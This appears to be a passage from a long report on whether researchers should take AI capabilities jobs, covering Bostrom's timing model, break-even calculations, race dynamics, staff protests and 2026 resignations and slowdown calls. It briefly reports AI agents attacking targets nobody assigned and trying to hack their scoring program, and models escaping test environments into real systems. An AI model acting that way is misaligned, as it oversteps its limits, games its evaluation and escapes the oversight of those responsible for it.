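When safety research hardly progresses, delaying AI leads to more deaths and brings almost no benefit. When it progresses very fast, a short delay is enough. Long delays make sense only when safety research progresses at a rate between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

The model's death rate is too high, which makes a short delay look more harmful than it would be. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean 205 million deaths a year, but the true number is about 60 million, because much of the world's population is young. With the true rate, and safety work that cuts risk by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. Bostrom also recognises that treatments for ageing developed without superintelligence would make waiting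 much less harmful. If people could expect the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would do less harm than a 10-year delay does now. As one reader objected, he never estimates how likely such treatments are.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people have more to gain from an early launch than young people do, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

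Some of Bostrom's readers want AI progress to go faster. One wrote on the forum LessWrong that pausing AI "would likely cause grave harm to billions of currently living people", but conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Many disagreements about speed begin with different estimates of that risk. Two people who value the same lives equally can reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 50.

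Bostrom's practical conclusion is more cautious than his simplest model. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system and use it for safety work, so he expects a few months spent at that stage to reduce the risk much more than the same time spent earlier. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A capabilities researcher can help speed up development but has little control over whether the pause happens. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which leaves it little time to pause alone.

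### Would later progress be more abrupt?

Another argument for speed is that slower progress now could make later progress more sudden. Suppose better training methods stop appearing for two years while the supply of chips triples each year. When progress resumes, companies can apply the new methods with nine times as much computing power, and capabilities may jump. This stock of unused computing power is called an overhang. If the methods had improved steadily, society would have had time to adapt to each generation of models, and safety researchers would have had stronger systems to study during those two years.

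Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He also warns that a pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or come so early that people refuse to support another one when it matters. Most of these dangers come from governments imposing a pause, but one person who turns down a job still adds to an overhang by leaving training methods slightly less advanced for the chips that exist.

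The overhang argument assumes that chip supply grows regardless of AI progress. Remmelt Ellen disputes this in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, in response to 80,000 Hours, which had raised the possibility of an overhang. AI companies were buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them, so their demand gave manufacturers a reason to expand. On this view, a capabilities researcher who makes models more useful also brings in money for more chips. The hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to computing power suggest that this effect is large.

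The overhang argument is stronger for a sudden stop in research than for a slowdown that chip makers can see coming. Chip factories take years to build, and companies would still use the chips they had already ordered if research slowed down this year. The argument also depends on progress staying steady. If AI systems take over the research that improves them, reaching that point sooner could bring forward the jump that the argument's proponents hope to avoid.

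### Less time to prepare

The main argument against speed, made by one of the advisers to 80,000 Hours, is that safety research and law take time. Amodei now says something similar about the whole field, writing that companies should pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Governments are also behind. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. Elections and committee hearings don't happen sooner when AI progress speeds up. If a dangerous system would arrive six months before a law requiring its developer to test it, delaying the system by six months could be very valuable.

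Faster progress at one company can also make its rivals less careful. If two companies each plan ten weeks of safety tests before releasing a model, and one finishes training a month early, the other may cut its tests to six weeks to avoid losing customers. The 10.5 minutes in the calculation measure only progress, so they leave out this effect. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

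The Effective Altruism Forum post against working at a frontier company takes the strictest position. Several software engineers had asked its writer whether to take such a job, and the answer is always "No". The writer believes that these companies mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and that none of them is on track to make those machines safe, so joining them is "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". The writer also advises against safety jobs, arguing that most safety work at the companies helps them build the next model or excuse building it.

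This argument depends on how quickly the risk can be reduced, as well as on how high it is. If the risk is 50 percent but safety research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is the best choice in Bostrom's model, because waiting gains so little. The writer adds that governments might use the time to agree on a worldwide halt to AI development. Someone who thinks a halt is achievable has a good reason to value delay even if the companies' safety research is making no progress, but anyone who considers both a halt and a technical solution unlikely has much less reason to.

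### The break-even for people alive today

A simple calculation shows how much extra risk would cancel out the benefit of speed. Suppose AI ended all deaths the moment it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the same expected loss comes from this much extinction risk:

**60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points**

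Getting AI a year sooner saves lives on average only if it raises the chance of extinction by less than 0.73 percentage points.

In the running calculation, the researcher's year of work brings AI progress forward by 10.5 minutes, or about one fifty-thousandth of a year. Ending all deaths that much sooner would save about 1,200 people. If each year sooner adds one percentage point of risk, the speedup also causes about 1,640 expected deaths, so the work causes about 440 more deaths than it prevents. If each year sooner adds only half a point, the expected deaths fall to 820 and the work saves about 380 lives on balance.

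If the risk were 20 percent and safety work removed a twentieth of it each year, a year's delay would lower the risk by a full percentage point. If the risk is 5 percent and shrinks at the same rate, a year's delay lowers it by only a quarter of a point, and faster progress is better. Nobody can measure the risk or the rate well enough to rule out either case. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

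A researcher's impact changes how many lives are saved and lost, but not which number is larger. For the star researcher who adds 5 hours and 15 minutes a year, the figures are about 36,000 lives saved and 49,000 lost. If others would soon have made most of the same discoveries, so that only about 1 minute remains, the figures fall to 114 and 156. A talented person therefore has more reason than an average one to find out whether the risk is above or below 0.73.

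The premises are extreme, and neither 1,200 nor 1,640 is a forecast. AI will not prevent every death from the day it arrives. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, the lives saved would fall to 120 and the break-even to 0.073 points, so a much smaller risk would make speed harmful. Drug trials would delay the first cures, but a ten-minute head start could still move the whole schedule forward by ten minutes, unless hospitals or regulators limited the pace. The calculation also assumes that progress made today brings AI's arrival forward by the same amount, although the researcher's lead may fade before then, and it leaves out every harm short of extinction.

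The break-even falls further if AI may well kill everyone no matter when it arrives. If the chance of that is 20 percent, only four-fifths of the people who die during a delay would have survived without the delay, so the break-even is about 0.6 percentage points.

### Future generations

All of this leaves out people who have not yet been born. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" considers them, and starts with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Stars are burning energy that could support life, and humanity may one day settle a vast number of them. By one of his estimates, each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for about 100 trillion human lives.

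He nevertheless concluded that someone who counts all these lives fully should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

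The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay then falls from 0.73 percentage points to less than one ten-millionth of a point. In the running example, speeding up AI by 10.5 minutes adds about a fifty-thousandth of a point to the risk. That is as bad as delaying the future by 200 years, which outweighs getting the benefits 10.5 minutes sooner.

A person who counts future generations fully can therefore judge speed only by whether it raises or lowers the chance of extinction. Bostrom points out that superintelligence could protect people from engineered pandemics and other dangers, so a delay leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. If those dangers were greater than the dangers of rushing AI, even someone who cared only about the distant future would want to go faster.

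Some people reject the premise. The reader who favours acceleration called such reasoning a ghastly moral stance that turns billions of living people into "a rounding error". But future people can change the answer even if they don't count fully. If all future generations together get ten times the weight of today's population, extinction becomes 11 times as bad and the break-even falls to about 0.07 points.

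Bostrom's two papers reach different conclusions because they consider the interests of different people. In the forum discussion of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics, so a reader who takes the 2026 paper as permission to race is ignoring the other paper.

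### Should a careful company lead?

Some people who think the field is moving too fast still want to work at its frontier, because they would rather have a careful company in the lead than a careless one. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, is an example. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. He even thinks people who care only about their own near future would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later.

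Carlsmith feels worse about an AI landscape without Anthropic than about today's. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publish what it finds and support regulation with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the AI race.

Carlsmith points out that comparing worlds with and without Anthropic depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing. The world without the company looks better if many of them would be doing safety research at non-profits or in government than if they had all stayed at its rivals. He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would cripple the business. His comparison is about the whole company, so it does not show that one more capabilities researcher would do good there. The company may already be advanced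 enough to do everything he values without another researcher.

Anthropic's account has changed little since its founding. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company aims for a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He says this strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

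Amodei admits "a real tension" because the strategy works best for the leading company, but staying ahead also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the choice, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is not a neutral judge. He also says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for hiring people to keep a company in the lead.

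A capabilities researcher could add to a careful company's lead. In the running example, suppose such a company employs a sixth of the field's 10,000 researchers. Adding half a researcher would speed the company up by about 63 minutes a year, six times the 10.5 minutes for the field as a whole. If the company kept the gain secret and used it for safety tests, it could release its model on the same date with an extra hour of testing. By Bostrom's reasoning, an hour of safety work on a finished AGI could be worth much more than an hour of it today.

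That benefit disappears if the company uses the hour to release its model sooner, and it shrinks if rivals copy the researcher's method or hire the candidate the researcher displaced. An applicant who finds the careful-leader argument convincing should therefore look for times when the company delayed a release or gave up part of its lead, and ask what the company lost by doing so.

Shaya Zarkesh's letter about Anthropic makes the more basic objection that believing a careful company needs to lead helps drive the race. Each company's attempt to stay ahead gives the others a reason to speed up, whatever its motives. Ellen notes that staff at all three leading companies could use the same argument to justify moving faster. The companies cannot all be the most careful, and their combined effort accelerates the field even if one of them is right.

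Google's alarmed response to ChatGPT gives this objection some support. A lead can discourage a rival that has no hope of catching up, but companies with Google's resources are rarely that far behind. The careful-leader argument is more convincing for a company that can persuade others to slow down, or that would stop if it saw clear danger, than for one that must keep racing to stay influential.

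### The 2026 calls to slow down

During 2026, several heads of frontier companies began saying publicly that AI was advancing too fast. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In September, soon after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the risks, Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki thought it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might require every company to slow down.

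In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he had thought a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought studying them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

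Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Across the industry, including at Anthropic, AI systems had begun to help build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring their work. He worried about what a more capable group with the same faults might do.

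OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call for slower AI development on the day he made it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The three men warned that rapid progress could be reckless and called for stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

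In his November essay, Amodei still says halting or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes that governments and industry in democratic countries control the pace together while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China. He also wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

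These statements are useful evidence for someone deciding whether to take a capabilities job. The executives know more than most people about what their models can do, and investors and customers give them strong reasons to prefer speed. Their motives are still open to question, because they could gain from rules that hold back smaller competitors. But if they are right that the field is moving too fast, any speedup a new researcher causes does harm, unless the researcher's employer offsets it by being more careful than its rivals.

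An executive can sincerely want the whole field to slow down and still want to hire the next good researcher, because slowing down alone would mostly help competitors. But as long as a binding limit on all companies held back the frontier, another capabilities researcher would do little to bring transformative AI closer, and the 10.5 minutes would shrink towards zero.

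## How staff influence a company by speaking up or leaving

The calculation so far covers only how much a researcher's work speeds up AI progress. Researchers can also influence their employer's decisions, such as how long to test a model or which laws to support. These decisions affect the work of everyone at the company, so changing one could matter far more than adding 10.5 minutes of progress a year.

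In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to a failing organisation, which are objecting from within ("voice") and leaving ("exit"). He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways kept giving poor service even as they lost customers to trucks. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had left, so few people remained to complain, and public money covered the railways' losses.

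Voice and exit affect each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might leave, but someone who can easily leave has less reason to complain. Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organisation's output affects everyone. Bad train service no longer affects a passenger who switches to a truck, but a researcher who leaves an AI company because its models seem dangerous still has to live in a world with those models, and so has good reason to keep opposing the company from outside.

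### Why scarce staff have bargaining power

Researchers can credibly threaten to leave if the company would struggle to replace them. The best AI researchers are in very short supply, and in 2025 companies competing for them offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

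Most employees have much less power on their own. Suppose a company employs 1,667 capabilities researchers, a sixth of the illustrative field. If one leaves, the assumed elasticity of 0.4 implies that the company's research slows by 0.024 percent, or about two hours a year. If a tenth of them leave together, it slows by about 4 percent. The slowdown may be brief, because a company whose staff grows 2.3-fold a year adds about 27 researchers a week and could replace them in about six weeks. The loss is much more serious if those who leave know how to carry out the largest training runs, or if they all join the same competitor.

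A joint protest also shows staff how many of their colleagues agree with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how much can depend on a single person. In a group of 100 employees, one might sign a letter even if nobody else does, a second once there is one name, a third once there are two, and so on, until all 100 have signed. If the second employee waits for two names instead, the letter stops at one signature, even though opinion in the group has hardly changed.

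Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them only when they have enough. This also protects the people who sign early. A manager can dismiss one objector as eccentric or sideline them, but doing the same to several hundred people would harm the company.

### What staff campaigns have changed

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Within a week it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

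Staff very probably caused Google's decision to give up the contract, since the company had been hoping for more military work and its customers and investors were not pressing it to withdraw. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google much more than drone warfare. The change at Google did not last. In 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons from its principles.

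OpenAI's staff threatened to leave far more forcefully in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By November 22 Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

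The staff's threat to leave worked because nearly everyone made it and Microsoft could have given them the chips to continue their research. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff may not deserve all the credit. Employees had money at stake too, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors had not said they dismissed Altman over safety. Still, OpenAI had given its board the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff overturned the board's first major decision against the chief executive. A researcher who joins a company to make it more careful may find that most colleagues use their bargaining power for something else.

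Written safety policies spread with less conflict. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set out which dangerous abilities it would test for and which safeguards each would require. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies. A few employees can write such a policy, so this looks like a good example of how a small team at one company might influence the whole industry.

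Competitors also had other reasons to act. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had been promoting the idea. Anthropic's example probably led others to publish sooner and influenced what they wrote, but governments would probably have asked for something similar anyway. The policies are also easy to change. In 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

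The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,300 signatures by September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Its signatories came from competing companies, so they could ask for a slowdown across the industry without asking their own employer to fall behind. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories addressed their request to the US government and did not ask their employers to stop anything. This made the letter easier to sign but makes its success hard to judge.

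Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. That summer, the companies' models had also broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, which alone would probably have led to some kind of pause. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports protests against data centres across the United States in the month of the letter. On August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

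The evidence of staff influence is better for some of OpenAI's political decisions. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that several researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state legislators instead of resisting regulation. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. A spokesperson said that debate among staff was healthy, but that OpenAI's policy positions depended mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now considered inevitable.

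OpenAI also showed that it would not tolerate some kinds of dissent. On October 1 it fired three employees who it said had mishandled sensitive information.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours advised that the hope of influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Events in 2026 suggest that researchers can have more influence than this implies, but most of it belongs to a small group whom any competitor would gladly hire. New recruits don't have that standing and may need years to earn it. Staff have also been most successful with decisions that cost the company little, such as giving up a small contract or a political donation. None of these campaigns stopped a frontier company for long from training more powerful models. The advice still seems right for most applicants, though less so for a well-known researcher who already works at a company.

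### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*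 (2026), he also urged other researchers to reconsider their work and use the moment "to call for different conditions".

Leaving cost Coxon money, because Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares and he left after four, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from making Anthropic look more valuable. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

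Coxon was more generous to Anthropic in interviews. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that he told WIRED it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not cutting corners on safety. But he worried about what competition would make it do later. He told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. As a first step, he proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI agree on limits on AI systems that improve themselves, perhaps followed by international agreements. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said he was leaving the industry altogether rather than moving to a more careful company.

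The announcement had reached more than 100 million people by the next day, according to MPR News. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that it had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Paddo thinks it drew more views because Coxon's former colleagues replied to it.

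Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said such fears were common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

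This resembles Granovetter's example. Once someone as senior as Hubinger had agreed in public, other employees took a smaller risk by doing the same. But Coxon had also prepared the announcement well. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Garfinkle (2026) offers another explanation in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*: the warning was old, but people had finally become scared enough to believe it. That is plausible after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies.

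Some readers were unconvinced. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact been at Anthropic for four months and had worked at OpenAI before that. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) complained that Coxon had not explained what people should do. That criticism is fair as far as the general public is concerned, but he did have proposals for companies and governments.

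The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The replies from Anthropic's staff are good evidence that people inside the company are sincerely afraid. If Ball is right, though, they are weaker evidence of how large the danger is than they seem, because people who work together and read the same arguments don't judge it independently.

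In the weeks that followed, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Dario Amodei published his call to slow down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* then covered discussions among AI companies about auditing one another, the start of a dialogue between the United States and China, and an accord between six AI companies and the White House.

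Coxon probably caused much less of this than the order of events suggests. The day before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Sanders had already proposed legislation against superintelligent AI. Amodei said he wrote his essay because of the automation of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which came before the resignation. He also opposed Coxon's remedy, a halt to training.

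The resignation drew attention to the risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public interest surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. The resignation may also have made Amodei's essay easier to publish, or brought it forward by a few days or weeks, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that.

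### The labour withdrawn and the message sent

When a researcher resigns publicly, the company loses their labour and the public hears their message. Under the assumptions used in this report, an average researcher's departure slows the field by 10.5 minutes a year. If Coxon was ten times as productive as average, his departure slows it by 105 minutes a year. His message would then need only a 1 in 420 chance of delaying the whole field by a month, or about 43,800 minutes, to matter as much as a year of his work. For an average researcher, a 1 in 4,200 chance would be enough.

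Most people who resign can expect a much smaller audience than Coxon's. As an invented example, suppose one public resignation in 50 attracts as much attention as his did, and that such attention has a 1 percent chance of delaying the field by a month. The message would then delay the field by about 9 minutes on average, slightly less than the effect of a year of an average researcher's labour. A warning can also backfire, because a government that hears that AI will soon be immensely powerful may decide to build it faster.

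People may also interpret a resignation differently from how the person leaving intended. Sharma had led a safety team at Anthropic. In *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, Kara (2026) treated his departure as a sign that governments' military demands were beginning to override companies' safeguards. Coxon's complaint was about competition between companies.

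A narrow demand is easier to understand and meet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Journalists reported on these agreements in May, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them. The timing and the company's public apology leave little doubt that the reporting caused the change. However, this was a very small concession compared with slowing down its research.

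Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation led him to write sooner, one of the few confirmed effects of that resignation. Benton, who was about to join METR, thinks even holding AI progress at its current pace would be a win, but he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent experts check their safety measures. Companies could meet most of these demands without agreeing to slow down.

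A resignation may achieve little when nobody hears the reason for it, as happened when the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. He had joined the American effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up, and he left the Los Alamos laboratory that December. The head of the British team there asked him to keep his reasons to himself, so his colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The laboratory tested the first bomb less than seven months later.

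In 1985 Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others had wanted to wait until after the test before debating how to use the bomb, which left them very little time. In July 1945 about 70 scientists on the project signed a petition urging President Truman to hold back, but it did not reach him before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Rotblat had more influence in the decades after he left. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Much of the value of his exit therefore came from later work that he could not have foreseen in 1944.

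### Bengio's appeal and the reasons to stay

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio appealed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once dismissed warnings about AI because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He now argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal for it, which is to make the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument that a company must stay ahead of China or less careful rivals, because he thinks none of them is ready to build advanced AI safely.

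Bengio also grants that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public and can use both to do good. He is not a neutral judge of where they should work, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire people like them. But he gave up his earlier view of the risk even though doing so troubled him, and his description of how people talk themselves into staying comes from experience.

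Several people who stayed had already explained why in their replies to Coxon. Hubinger answered that Anthropic is trying its best, though it is not clearly on track to solve the problem. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Benton, who left, said his former colleagues face the same dilemma, since less conscientious people may take their place if they stop, but they may take part in something enormously harmful if they continue.

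Their replies defend safety jobs better than capabilities jobs. Hubinger's team can study the dangers of the strongest models, and some of that work would be difficult elsewhere. A capabilities researcher who thinks the field is moving too fast adds to the problem with every successful experiment, and needs a realistic chance of influencing the company to justify staying. That chance can be small, because the harm from one person's work is also small under the assumptions used so far. Delaying the whole field by a week would make up for about 960 years of an average researcher's work, so a 1 in 960 chance of doing so each year would offset the harm on average. Few researchers can know whether their chance is above or below that.

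Staff can combine the two approaches by speaking publicly while staying, as Hubinger did, but this has risks. Executives may see outspoken safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about technical decisions, while someone who speaks quietly to the right manager may get a better test added to the next release. But if everyone keeps their doubts private, outsiders may assume that the experts have things under control. Employees may also overestimate the danger to their careers, since firing a well-known researcher for a calm and truthful statement would draw much more attention to it.

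### Who remains at the company

An AI company can lose its most careful employees in the same way that Hirschman's railway lost the customers most likely to complain. Suppose 15 members of a 50-person safety team would object to a rushed release. If ten of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would approve it, only five objectors remain, and managers can ignore their objections much more easily.

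OpenAI may have lost some internal pressure for caution when a group of employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, since several of them were especially worried about safety. They were therefore absent in 2023, when more than 700 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. A dozen more people would hardly have changed that count, but some of those who left had been senior and might have persuaded others to hesitate before signing. Their exit also created another company developing frontier AI, so it did not simply reduce the labour going into that work.

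Staff who stay may gradually become less effective. Hirschman gives the example of Lyndon Johnson's White House, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became known as the resident dissenters. Others expected their objections, listened politely and carried on. This could let the dissenters feel they had done their duty and the president feel he had heard both sides. A frontier company could treat its safety staff the same way, especially if it can cite their presence as proof of its caution.

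Insiders may also come to share their employer's view. Bengio told Fortune (2026), months before his appeal, that many leaders of AI companies shared his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon said his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they thought the whole effort might well end in disaster.

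The replies to Coxon suggest that people at Anthropic do not necessarily stop worrying about AI. Many still think it could kill everyone. But they may come to believe that the race will continue whatever they do, which lets them keep working there despite almost any amount of danger. Some may have believed this before they joined, since people who reject it are less likely to apply.

Before accepting a job, a researcher can guard against this by writing down what would make them leave. The condition should be specific, such as the company releasing a model over its own safety team's objections or dropping a written safeguard without replacing it. A friend who doesn't work in AI could keep a copy and ask about it once a year. This would make a change of mind easier to notice, though it would not show whether the original judgement was right.

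## What the same person could do elsewhere

A researcher who turns down a frontier company will presumably work somewhere else, and that work has an impact too. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best option the person gives up. For someone who chooses by impact, a job is worth taking only if it does more good than that option:

**net impact of taking the job = impact of the job − impact of the next-best option**

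Taking a capabilities job that does a little good is a mistake if the same person would have done far more good at a university or a government institute. The discounts for displacement and duplicated discoveries also apply to the alternative, since safety organisations have other applicants.

### How crowded the fields are

Far fewer people research AI safety than AI capabilities, though nobody knows the exact ratio. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in a 2022 count. About 100 of the 600 worked at three outside organizations that test AI companies' models: 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The US counterpart to the UK institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about 10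 staff.

These figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. One reader noticed that the new count had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true number today might be 50 to 100 percent above the current estimate. The company figures look especially low, at 40 technical safety researchers for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

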